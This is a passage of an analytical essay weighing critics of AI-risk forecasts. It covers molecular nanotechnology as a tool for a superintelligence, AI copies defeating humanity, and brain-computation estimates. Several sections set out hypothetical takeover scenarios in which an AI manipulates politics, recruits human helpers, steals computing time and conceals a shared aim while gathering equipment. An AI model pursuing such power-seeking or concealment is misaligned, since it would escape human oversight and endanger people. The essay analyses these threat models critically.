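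The experiment also ran at 4 kelvin, where thermal shaking is nearly nine times smaller than at room temperature for a mounting of the same stiffness, so it does not test Jones's objection about heat. It does not test his objections about friction, motors or valves either, because nothing the team built has moving parts. The equipment also does not help to build anything else. Each tool molecule delivers one carbon pair, and a larger output would require many such instruments. People made the chip, the microscope and the tool molecules by ordinary means, but a self-copying factory would have to do all of that work itself.

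GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014) records Moriarty's optimistic estimate that researchers might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, without being able to scale the process up. He thought anything more advanced was extremely unlikely before then. He expected the method to work for a fairly narrow set of materials and considered silicon more promising than diamond. In 2023 he told titotal that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe.

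Twelve years into those thirty, the two four-carbon chains built on a silicon surface are not yet the small solid particles he had in mind. But they were built upwards from the surface in repeated, controlled steps, as such particles would have to be, so his date of about 2044 now looks reasonable and perhaps cautious. He was right about silicon. Drexler's date of 2015 for nanotechnology and Yudkowsky's guess of 2010 at the latest both passed before anyone had placed a single carbon pair this way.

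## What became of nanotechnology in AI risk arguments?

Around 2000, the singularitarians feared that people would build molecular assemblers before anyone had built a superintelligence. By 2008, Yudkowsky was warning that a superintelligence would build them itself. Most of the chemists' and physicists' objections no longer applied to his argument, because they concerned what people could build and how soon. Other writers later left assemblers out and could still argue that AI might defeat humanity, though more slowly and with more help from people.

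### Drexler gives up accidental grey goo

In June 2004 Drexler and Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal Nanotechnology. In the abstract, part of which Boing Boing (2004) reprinted, they wrote that a manufacturing system doesn't need to be able to move about, use natural resources, mutate or copy itself. A factory that stays in place and runs on purified chemicals can't escape and consume the living world. According to University of Toronto Magazine, they also argued that natural chemicals vary too much for one kind of machine to feed on everything.

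They still thought that physics allowed such a machine, but that someone would have to design it on purpose. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix said that, unlike an ordinary nanofactory, it would have to be tiny and mobile, carry its own computer, and gather and process its own raw materials. He saw no practical use for it, though he expected somebody to try building one eventually.

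Drexler and Phoenix made this retreat in response to a complaint about public alarm, not to Smalley's chemistry. If Smalley had been right, grey goo would have been impossible under any design, and Drexler did not concede this. He had replaced free-moving assemblers with a desktop factory by 1992, so he could have made the correction twelve years earlier. Smalley had also accused him of frightening children. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered public debate and drawn attention away from research and strategic competition. Phoenix told GiveWell that leaders of the nanotechnology industry had turned against molecular manufacturing because they feared its reputation would cost them funding.

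This did little to weaken the singularitarians' argument. Yudkowsky had always thought nanotechnological war more likely than an accident, and Bostrom had ranked accidental grey goo only sixth on his list of risks. Weapons, including replicators that someone built deliberately, remained as dangerous as before.

### A tool for a superintelligence

Yudkowsky (2008) gave nanotechnology its new role in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that an AI running on a computer would need other people or machines to act on the physical world for it. If it thought a million times faster than people, their actions would take a very long time relative to its thinking, so it would have reason to get fast tools of its own. Yudkowsky imagined it designing proteins, getting an existing laboratory to make them, and using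 them as crude molecular machines to build better ones, until it had machinery of the kind Drexler described.

He guessed that this might take a week from the moment the AI could work out how proteins fold. At a millionfold speed-up, the AI would do about 19,000 years of thinking in that week. He said he had invented the whole scenario, and thought even he might come up with a better one given that much time.

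The older argument required people to invent assemblers, and Yudkowsky needed that to happen by about 2010, so slow laboratory progress counted directly against him. In the new argument, the inventor is an AI far better at engineering than any person, so decades of slow human progress are much weaker evidence against it. A critic now has to show that assemblers can't work no matter who designs them, or that something other than limited intelligence is holding researchers back. This makes the premise easier to defend and much harder to test.

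*For FAI* (2013), a post on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, argued for dropping nanotechnology from AI risk arguments. The writer, who used the name leplen, was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science. This is a borderline case of outside criticism, because leplen had relevant expertise but was already convinced that AI was dangerous. An AI could take control by manipulating people and rigging elections, leplen wrote, so the argument didn't need a technology that might be physically impossible. Adding nanotechnology makes the story more vivid but less probable, and a materials scientist who doubts that part may stop reading.

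Yudkowsky replied that *Nanosystems* contained the physics and that "All of this discussion has already been done." But Jones and Moriarty had already published objections that *Nanosystems* does not answer, and he ignored them in this reply. To make his own case, leplen needed to point to an error in the book, but he admitted he had read only the first chapters of the dissertation behind it. Another commenter, who had tried to make a career in molecular nanotechnology, thought Drexler had the physics right. But he said Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build such nanotechnology went well beyond Drexler's.

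Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes both of nanotechnology's roles. Bostrom retold Yudkowsky's scenario as an illustration, and described an AI that prepares in secret before striking with weapons that molecular manufacturing might supply. He also kept his 2002 argument that superintelligence should arrive before advanced nanotechnology. But he noted that an AI might not need new weapons if it could manipulate politics and markets or seize existing weapons, though he thought these methods might be needlessly slow.

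In "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky called nanotechnology a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He argued that Drexler's calculations showed it was physically attainable, and that it would be enough to cause disaster. His example was "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic self-copying machines that would spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. He also suggested that a well-behaved AI might use nanomachines to destroy the world's graphics processors and so prevent people from building dangerous AIs, though he gave this only as an example and did not recommend it.

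The diamondoid bacteria fit badly with the idea of a lower bound. They move about, live off natural resources and copy themselves, all abilities that Drexler and Phoenix said a factory doesn't need. Drexler repeated the distinction in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, where he said that grey goo had nothing to do with factory-style machinery. Even if all his calculations are right, they support the factory, and the bacteria would still require the further inventions on Phoenix's list.

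Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, relied more on biology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. They argued that a superintelligence could improve on living cells, which are already molecular machines that copy themselves. In the book's long fictional example, the AI first gains power through stolen computing time, human helpers and an engineered disease, and advanced molecular machines appear late in the story.

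In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones accepted half of this argument. He called organisms proof that machines can move, make chemicals and process information at the nanoscale, but thought molecular manufacturing was unlikely to outperform them at their own tasks. A commenter on *For FAI* had raised the usual reply, that jets outfly birds. A biologist answered that jets depend on concentrated fuel and an industrial base, which birds don't have. The biologist thought engineered molecular machines might beat cells in the same way, by using electricity and parts made elsewhere. A factory could provide that support, but a machine living in the wild would have to do without it.

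### Could an AI work out how proteins fold?

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Predicting the shape from the sequence was a famous unsolved problem in biology when Yudkowsky wrote his chapter. His scenario required the reverse, finding a sequence that would fold into a protein that can do a chosen job.

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky recalled unnamed critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers. Their doubts had some mathematical support. In 1998 the computer scientists Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that a simplified version of the problem, in which chains of two kinds of unit fold on a grid, is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem without the computation growing explosively as the chain gets longer, and most experts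 think none exists. On *For FAI*, one commenter accepted that predicting how proteins fold might be manageable but expected designing them to be much harder.

Proofs of this kind concern the hardest cases. Evolution has discarded most proteins that don't fold reliably, so the folding of those in living things is unusually easy to predict. A designer can choose even easier ones. Another commenter in the same discussion, who had a background in computer science, imagined a program that could predict only 1% of sequences and gave up on the rest. If that 1% contained enough useful shapes, the designer could stay within it. Programmers already work this way, writing programs that do what they want even though no general method can tell what an arbitrary program will do.

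Experiments supported this too. In 2003, five years before Yudkowsky's chapter, the biochemist David Baker's group designed Top7, a protein with a fold unknown in nature, and showed that the real molecule took the intended shape. Researchers had succeeded in designing some carefully chosen proteins while they still could not reliably predict the shapes of most natural ones.

In late 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. DeepMind trained it in a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors. The critics who had said the task would need planet-sized computers were wrong by an enormous margin, and it did not need a superintelligence either.

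AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over five decades, rather than reasoning from physics alone. It predicts a protein's shape, which is only part of knowing how the protein moves, what it binds to and how fast it drives a reaction. Design programs such as RFdiffusion, which Baker's group released in 2023, go further and propose new proteins to bind a chosen target. Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. Researchers still generally have to make and test a batch of candidates to find one that works. But using software to design proteins for a purpose, the first stage of Yudkowsky's scenario, is now ordinary research.

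The later stages have no such support. Soft protein machines that work in water would have to build hard machines that work without it. Jones told GiveWell that it was completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, but that he couldn't rule it out on specific technical grounds. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he would keep the water for as long as possible, because it moves and turns molecules on its own, and replace its functions with machinery one at a time. Yudkowsky's one-week scenario depended on this transition, which even Drexler had written little about and described only in outline.

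### Open Philanthropy asks around

Open Philanthropy, an American funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, looked into the matter in 2014 and 2015. Its researcher Nick Beckstead spoke to Moriarty, Jones, Phoenix, Drexler and Adam Marblestone, an MIT neurotechnologist who also advised the funder. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined one of the conversations with Drexler. Beckstead disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford.

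Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reported little consensus on whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive. By then, Drexler preferred the term "atomically precise manufacturing" for what his factories would do. The five people generally found some form of it plausible in principle, but they may have had different forms in mind. Moriarty expected it to work for a narrow set of materials, while Drexler expected it to make everything modern industry can make and more.

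They also disagreed about dates. Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might build them in that time. Phoenix thought a secret government project could take as little as ten years and might give no warning. Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone all thought dangerous forms of the technology were further away. More than ten years have passed without a nanofactory, but as far as anyone knows, nobody made the kind of effort Drexler and Phoenix had in mind. Phoenix estimated spending on the whole field at about $1 million a year.

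Phoenix worried most about weapons. If each factory could copy itself in a day, one factory would become about a billion in thirty days. Jones was less concerned, because the price of a product also has to cover the cost of developing it, and because cheap robot weapons seemed likely to become a threat sooner. His point about price applies to a company selling nanofactories, but not to a government that had already paid for the development and wanted to make as many weapons as possible.

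The funder concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk and that policy research might be better postponed until experts agreed on feasibility. It was still talking to Drexler and Marblestone in September 2016 (Open Philanthropy 2016). Its suggested research topics included how nanotechnology would affect AI, since Drexler estimated that nanotechnology could cut the power needed for computing by a factor of about a million. The topics did not include how AI would affect nanotechnology, the question Yudkowsky's argument had depended on since 2008.

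### titotal and Kokotajlo

titotal took up that question in 2023, after tracing the failed attempts to build with diamond. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" had no scientific history, and its first appearance online seemed to be a post by Yudkowsky in September 2021. At the current pace, titotal guessed, Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. AI might speed the research up, but laboratory work would hold it back, and people would have a good chance of noticing an AI that tried to build such machines.

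Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, replied that this missed the main disagreement. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce such a factory within a lifetime, but he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. The two then exchanged probability estimates.

| Question | titotal | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying nanofactory made of diamond-like material possible in principle? | 0–10% | About 80% |
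| Is something self-copying and better than existing life possible in any material? | Above 95% | About 95% |
| Would a million superintelligences build a very powerful nanofactory within a few years? | Probably not (no figure) | About 50%, but only about 5% for a diamond-like one |

titotal and Kokotajlo agree less in the second row than the figures suggest. titotal required only something more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and had no idea how much more impressive it could be, while Kokotajlo required a dramatically more capable, programmable machine. Kokotajlo also admitted that he made up his 50%, and suspected that titotal's figures were no better founded. In the first row, titotal reasoned that a long chain of steps fails if any one step does. Kokotajlo gave no argument for his 80%, and allowed that the obstacles titotal described might be insurmountable.

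Most of the rest of the exchange was about the million superintelligences, which Kokotajlo expected by 2030. titotal called this "a very wild claim" and cited Open Philanthropy analyst Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. That estimate came from her 2020 report, and she had raised it to 35% in 2022. AI has since advanced fast enough that 2030 no longer looks wild, but this doesn't affect the arguments about chemistry.

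titotal made a better point about the human helpers. Kokotajlo had supposed that the AIs would have an obedient nation to do their laboratory work, so that they would need neither secrecy nor robots. But if AIs could command a nation so completely that nobody raised the alarm, titotal asked, why would they need nanotechnology? In Kokotajlo's version, as in the 2025 book, the machines arrive after the AI has already become very powerful by other means.

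The 2026 experiment on silicon is evidence about both sets of guesses. titotal had written that placing "one measly dimer on a surface turned out to be too hard", and that placing the next one would bring new problems. Cowie and colleagues have since placed dimers reliably, many of them beside or on top of earlier ones. The difficulty titotal cited was therefore overcome in less than three years, and a minimum of 60 years now looks too confident. Another problem titotal had described, the tool pulling a hydrogen atom off the surface, occurred in only 9 of 351 attempts. The experiment did not test whether tools packed closely together would fuse, because the team spread them thinly.

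It barely affects titotal's low figure for diamond, since the team built on silicon. It mildly supports Kokotajlo's view that a good enough material would succeed before the theoretical best. But his 50% depends on how many more experiments and simulations a factory would take. That could be thousands of times more than people have done so far, or billions, and a few hundred well-placed carbon pairs don't narrow the range much.

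### Defeating humanity without it

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, published "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" in June 2022, the same month as "AGI Ruin". He described the standard story, in which a superintelligence invents overwhelming technology, but based his own argument on AIs no more capable than skilled people. Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so by his estimate the computers that trained the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year. These copies could earn money, do research, win human allies, and acquire robots and a safe place to run. If they all wanted to take control, he argued, people would face something like a hostile population that they couldn't arrest because its members had no bodies.

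This is close to what leplen had asked for nine years earlier. There is no sign that Karnofsky had read the post, and his own reason was to reach readers who found superintelligence hard to believe in. His argument doesn't need assemblers, but it does require that the copies share an aim and conceal it, and that people let them gather enough equipment before anyone reacts.

How much the case for AI risk weakens without nanotechnology depends on its role in the argument. Nanotechnology makes a story less probable when it is a required step, as leplen said, but it can only add to the total probability when it is one of several routes to power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI had five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Without one of them it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Real routes are not independent, because a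 vigilant government might block several at once. Nanotechnology matters more in that case, since its appeal was that it would need so little human cooperation. A writer who loses a favourite example should still lower the estimate a little, and Yudkowsky chose this one because he thought it was the best understood.

Without assemblers or something equally powerful, an AI would depend on people for a long time. People would have to run its power stations and make its chips until robots could replace them. That would probably take years, during which people might notice and resist. Karnofsky's argument allows for those years. Yudkowsky's scenario, in which everyone dies at the same moment with no earlier struggle, still requires a technology that nobody has shown to be possible.

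## Did neuroscience refute forecasts based on the brain?

The scientists who criticised Ray Kurzweil's forecasts were right that nobody would understand or copy a human brain by the mid-2020s. Some also concluded that human-level AI would have to wait until somebody did, but events have contradicted them. Both sides often failed to distinguish three claims: that brains are hard to understand, that they are hard to copy, and that AI requires people to do one or the other.

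### From the retina to a date

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing a brain does and asked when $1,000 would buy that much. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers knew roughly what it does and had written robot vision programs that do something similar. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

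Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. He checked the estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of the estimated power. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

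Moravec estimated when machines would match the brain by extending the trend in how much computing power a given sum would buy. That amount had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that pace, cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s.

Kurzweil collected several estimates of this kind, mostly between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, and raised the target to 10¹⁶ to be cautious. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2020, although a calculation in the book's appendix gave 2023. He expected the software to come from brain scans. He predicted that researchers would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, that engineers would use what they learned to build human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, and that the Singularity would follow in 2045.

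Moravec's hardware forecast was good. A $699 graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2020 could do about 10¹⁴ operations a second at the low precision that AI programs use. Kurzweil's target for that year was about a hundred times too high.

### How far the target can move

Another way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count the signals that neurons send one another across junctions called synapses. This method multiplies three numbers that nobody knows precisely: the number of synapses, the signals each one carries per second, and the arithmetic operations needed to imitate one signal's effect.

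| Assumptions | Synapses | Signals per second at each | Operations per signal | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Middle | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 10 | 10¹⁵ |
| High | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

No input changes by more than a factor of 100 between the low and high rows, but the total changes by a factor of 10,000. Kurzweil's upper bound is two million times the low figure. He meant it for uploading a particular person, which might require simulating each neuron in detail, and he thought matching a brain's abilities would take far less computation.

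Kurzweil also had a good reply to anyone who attacked his estimate. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, an estimate that is a thousand times too low delays the forecast by only ten years, because ten doublings multiply computing power by 1,024. He expected the doublings to speed up, so he put the delay at about eight years. But the length of the delay depends on how fast the doublings come. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI found that the performance of graphics processors per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. At that rate, the same error would delay the forecast by 25 years.

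Buyers can also spend more than $1,000. Moravec thought nobody would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person when people were so plentiful. AI companies have since spent billions, because they can run many copies of a model once they have trained it.

### Understanding a brain

David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, accepted that computers and brain scanners were improving exponentially. But in *The Singularity is Far*, Linden (2011) accused Kurzweil of confusing data collection with insight. Sequencing the human genome had not shown how a fertilised egg becomes a baby, and the Allen Brain Atlas, which maps where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, had produced few "Eureka!" moments. Linden thought understanding was growing along a "stubbornly linear" path.

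Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had paid for that atlas. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in October 2011, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that progress might even slow down. They described a "complexity brake": the further researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Gerald Loeb, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, made a similar point in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015). He wrote that engineers could soon fit as many transistors on silicon as the brain has neurons, but that neuroscientists had meanwhile learned that a neuron does far more than a transistor. He compared this with astronomers discovering billions of galaxies beyond the solar system while engineers were sending probes to its edge.

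Kurzweil admitted that nobody can predict the course of a single research project. He compared technology to a gas, in which each molecule moves unpredictably but the whole obeys simple laws. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) found this roughly right for technology in general but very hard to apply to any one problem, because each has its own obstacles and breakthroughs. Understanding the brain is one such problem, so the gas comparison gives little reason to expect it to be solved on Kurzweil's schedule.

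PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, complained in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010) that Kurzweil had not established how much neuroscientists knew, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning. Without those figures, Myers saw no reason to choose twenty years over five or fifty. Kurzweil's best evidence was that the resolution of brain scanners roughly doubled every year. This is a measure of data, not of what neuroscientists know, so it answers neither Linden's objection nor Myers's.

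The critics had no measurement either. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, pointed out in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) that qualitative claims about slow progress can't show that researchers will miss a particular date.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, began by accusing Allen of not having read his book, which he had written to answer such criticisms. He also challenged the idea that software improves slowly, citing a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This is good evidence about software for well-defined problems, but much weaker evidence about neuroscience, where researchers often don't know what form an answer would take.

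The science writer Carl Zimmer visited researchers working on the technologies that Kurzweil was counting on, and reported in Scientific American that none of them took Kurzweil's vision of the future seriously. They were right about the brain, and as of late 2026 nobody has the effective models of the whole brain that Kurzweil expected by the mid-2020s.

### Copying a brain

Kurzweil thought the brain's design must be simpler than the brain looks, because it has to fit into the genome. The human genome takes up about 800 million bytes, and removing repetition reduces it to about 50 million. He assigned half of that to the brain, or 25 million bytes, which he equated to about a million lines of code. Terrence Sejnowski, a prominent computational neuroscientist, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

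Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), replied that the genome does not contain a design for the brain. Genes produce proteins, the proteins act on each other and on neighbouring cells, and the brain develops through these interactions. One protein, RHEB, is a chain of 184 amino acids, which Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists still needed experiments to learn that it works with other proteins to control how cells multiply.

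Kurzweil answered that he had offered the genome only as a limit on how complex the brain's design could be, not as a way to reverse-engineer the brain. He added that the brain is very repetitive, and gave the example of the cerebellum, which helps people learn skills such as catching a ball and repeats a module of four neuron types about ten billion times. Myers replied that this was like counting the transistors in an Intel chip and concluding that Microsoft Word must be simple.

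Kurzweil was right that the genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain separately. But Myers was right that nobody can work out the finished brain from the genome without also knowing how an embryo develops. An adult brain also contains what its owner has learned, which isn't in the genome. A million lines of code might therefore be enough for a program that can learn, but they wouldn't contain what it later learned.

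Kurzweil proposed copying a particular person's brain by scanning it from inside with billions of nanobots. Linden pointed out that each nanobot would be about half as wide as a typical neuron's body and would have to move through tissue whose cells have almost no space between them. He compared this to a Volkswagen crossing a car park full of SUVs half an inch apart, with vital cables filling the gaps. Each nanobot would also need a power supply and a way to evade the brain's immune cells. Linden thought engineers might eventually solve these problems, but not in the 2020s.

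The economist Robin Hanson instead favoured scanning a preserved brain and simulating its parts without understanding the whole. Allen and Greaves also doubted this method. They compared it to simulating a bird's flight, arguing that a complete anatomical drawing of the bird would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discussed their essay. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed copying without understanding. Hanson recorded the reply on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in a post titled *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, "ems" being his word for emulated people.

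Researchers have since mapped much more of the brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Another team used the map to build a simplified simulation that correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and trigger feeding. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses.

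A human brain is about 1.5 million times the size of that piece. Wiring diagrams also leave out much of what a simulation needs, such as the strength of each synapse and how each neuron responds to its inputs. Since 1986, biologists have had the wiring diagram of a worm with just 302 neurons, but they still can't simulate everything it does.

Some neuroscientists were as optimistic as Kurzweil. A commenter answered Myers by citing Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Switzerland who had said that researchers could simulate a human brain within ten years. Markram later helped found the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 without producing such a simulation. Nobody has yet emulated even a mouse's brain.

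### Yudkowsky's own views of the brain

Objections to Kurzweil's curves did little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because he rejected the curves too. In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed Kurzweil's book in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*. Aaronson saw no reason to expect so many trends to continue unabated and guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia".

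In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky agreed that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, was useless for predicting when AI would arrive, because that depended on research breakthroughs. But he thought Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight had looked fifty years off or impossible even when it was five years off. His argument is also a good answer to the complexity brake, and it would have been an equally good answer to his own view around 2000, when he was aiming to have AI by 2010.

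His own views about the brain were also criticised. "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which he wrote in 2002, drew on evolutionary psychology and described human intelligence as a set of interdependent parts that evolution had shaped for different jobs. On that view, a designer has to work out many separate parts.

Jacob Cannell, a programmer, argued on LessWrong in 2015 that most of the brain is a general learning system whose regions specialize through experience. In one experiment, neuroscientists had rerouted signals from a ferret's eyes to the part of its brain that normally processes sound, and neurons there began to respond to images. The success of large neural networks, which learn many different skills through one method of training, shows that Cannell's idea works for machines but is only indirect evidence about brains. As a member of the LessWrong community, Cannell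 was not an outside critic.

In 2022 he challenged another of Yudkowsky's beliefs, that evolution had left the brain very far from the physical limits of efficiency. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum known as the Landauer limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If its synapses carry 10¹⁴ signals a second, each signal uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, nearly 70 million times the limit. Yudkowsky put the gap at about a factor of a million. Either figure would mean that hardware could still become much more efficient after AI had matched the brain, and an intelligence explosion might achieve those gains quickly.

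Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, objected that a synaptic signal does much more than erase one bit. A synapse in effect multiplies and adds, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch. Erasing bits reliably takes more energy than the theoretical minimum, and sending signals along wires takes still more. After allowing for all this, he concluded that the brain is close to the practical limits of efficiency. An AI that matched it would have little room left for hardware improvement, so Cannell expected a slower takeoff. He also expected human-level AI sooner, because a brain that efficient could not be doing much more computing than existing processors.

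In 2023 Jake Cannell wrote that Yudkowsky was "completely out of his depth" on the physics. The LessWrong post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argued that Cannell's analysis of energy was flawed. Among the disputed points was his claim that reliable erasure takes about 50 times the minimum energy, which he defended by citing Landauer and later physicists. Another reader posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* because he couldn't judge the physics himself, and was puzzled that so few people had discussed something so important.

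The best reply to Cannell came from a commenter on *Brain Efficiency*, who doubted that a fast takeoff needs better hardware, since someone might find better algorithms for existing chips. Factories also make enough chips to run enormous numbers of brain-like AIs, even at present efficiency. If so, Cannell could be right about the physics of the brain and the danger would be much the same. How quickly better algorithms would arrive depends on the returns to research, which economists have modelled separately.

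### A range in place of a number

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He compared four kinds of estimate. The first adds up the brain's mechanisms, as in the table above. The second starts with a brain region whose tasks programs can already perform and scales up, as Moravec had done with the retina. The third uses physical limits on the brain's energy, and the fourth is based on the amount of communication within the brain.

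Carlsmith counted signals and got a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to do what a brain does, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. A comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* stressed that he was asking how much computing would be enough to model the brain, rather than how much the brain itself does, a distinction readers often missed. Carlsmith also warned that the right software might be very hard to create. With this report, the forecasters had accepted two of the complaints about Kurzweil, that he was too sure of his number and too relaxed about the software.

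Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, used the range in her 2020 report on "biological anchors" to estimate how much computing it takes to train a transformative AI, which is far more than it takes to run one. Her lowest anchor was the computing a brain does in a human lifetime, which is 10²⁴ operations if it does 10¹⁵ a second for 10⁹ seconds, about 30 years. The highest was all the computing that nervous systems had done over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. The anchors in between were estimates of the computing needed to train a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain. Cotra weighted the anchors and arrived at a median date of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

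The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so her forecast depended far more on how she weighted them than on any fact about neurons. In December 2021, Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach, arguing that AI would not work the way brains or evolution do, so the computing they use is no guide to how much AI needs. He cited Moravec as an earlier failure of the method. Several readers answered that he had misread Moravec, whose 1988 book forecast that a personal computer would match the brain's computing power in about 40 years.

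Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025. That is only a few hundred times Cotra's lifetime anchor and a tiny fraction of her evolutionary one, so the low end of her range was the better guide to how much computation AI would need.

### Expert performance without a theory of the brain

Allen and Greaves wrote that people could not create the software for a singularity without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition". In *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a 2011 LessWrong discussion of their essay, one reader objected that they were too focused on replicating human intelligence. Allen and Greaves had also considered building AI from scratch, but they thought that AI research was far from succeeding and that the complexity brake would slow it too.

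Engineers built modern AI systems without having to work out how the cortex thinks. They set up a large network of simple units, give it examples, and let a program adjust billions of numbers until the network's answers improve. They still can't fully explain how their own networks reach an answer. Neuroscience did contribute to AI, since the units descend from simplified models of neurons that scientists proposed in the 1940s and 1950s. The complexity brake may well slow attempts to understand intelligence, but it did not stop people from producing intelligence by training networks.

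Mathematics provides the clearest evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, early December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

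Loeb predicted in 2015 that dense networks of "1950s style neurons" would be hugely disruptive and would probably make whole professions obsolete, even if engineers never made them more like real neurons. He objected only to calling the result human intelligence. Linden disputed the predicted dates for nanobots and uploading, and has been right about both. The stronger claims that Allen and Greaves made about software no longer hold, and Aaronson's guess of centuries now looks far too long.

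Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for the end of the 2020s. That date now looks much more plausible than his reasons for it, since he expected the methods to come from models of the brain that nobody has yet built. Moravec came closer to predicting how AI actually developed. In 1998 he noticed that the genome is far too small to specify the brain's connections and took this as a sign that learning determines most of them. He predicted that large computers would process big sets of training examples, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into huge numbers of smaller machines.

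## Does intelligence bring a drive for power?

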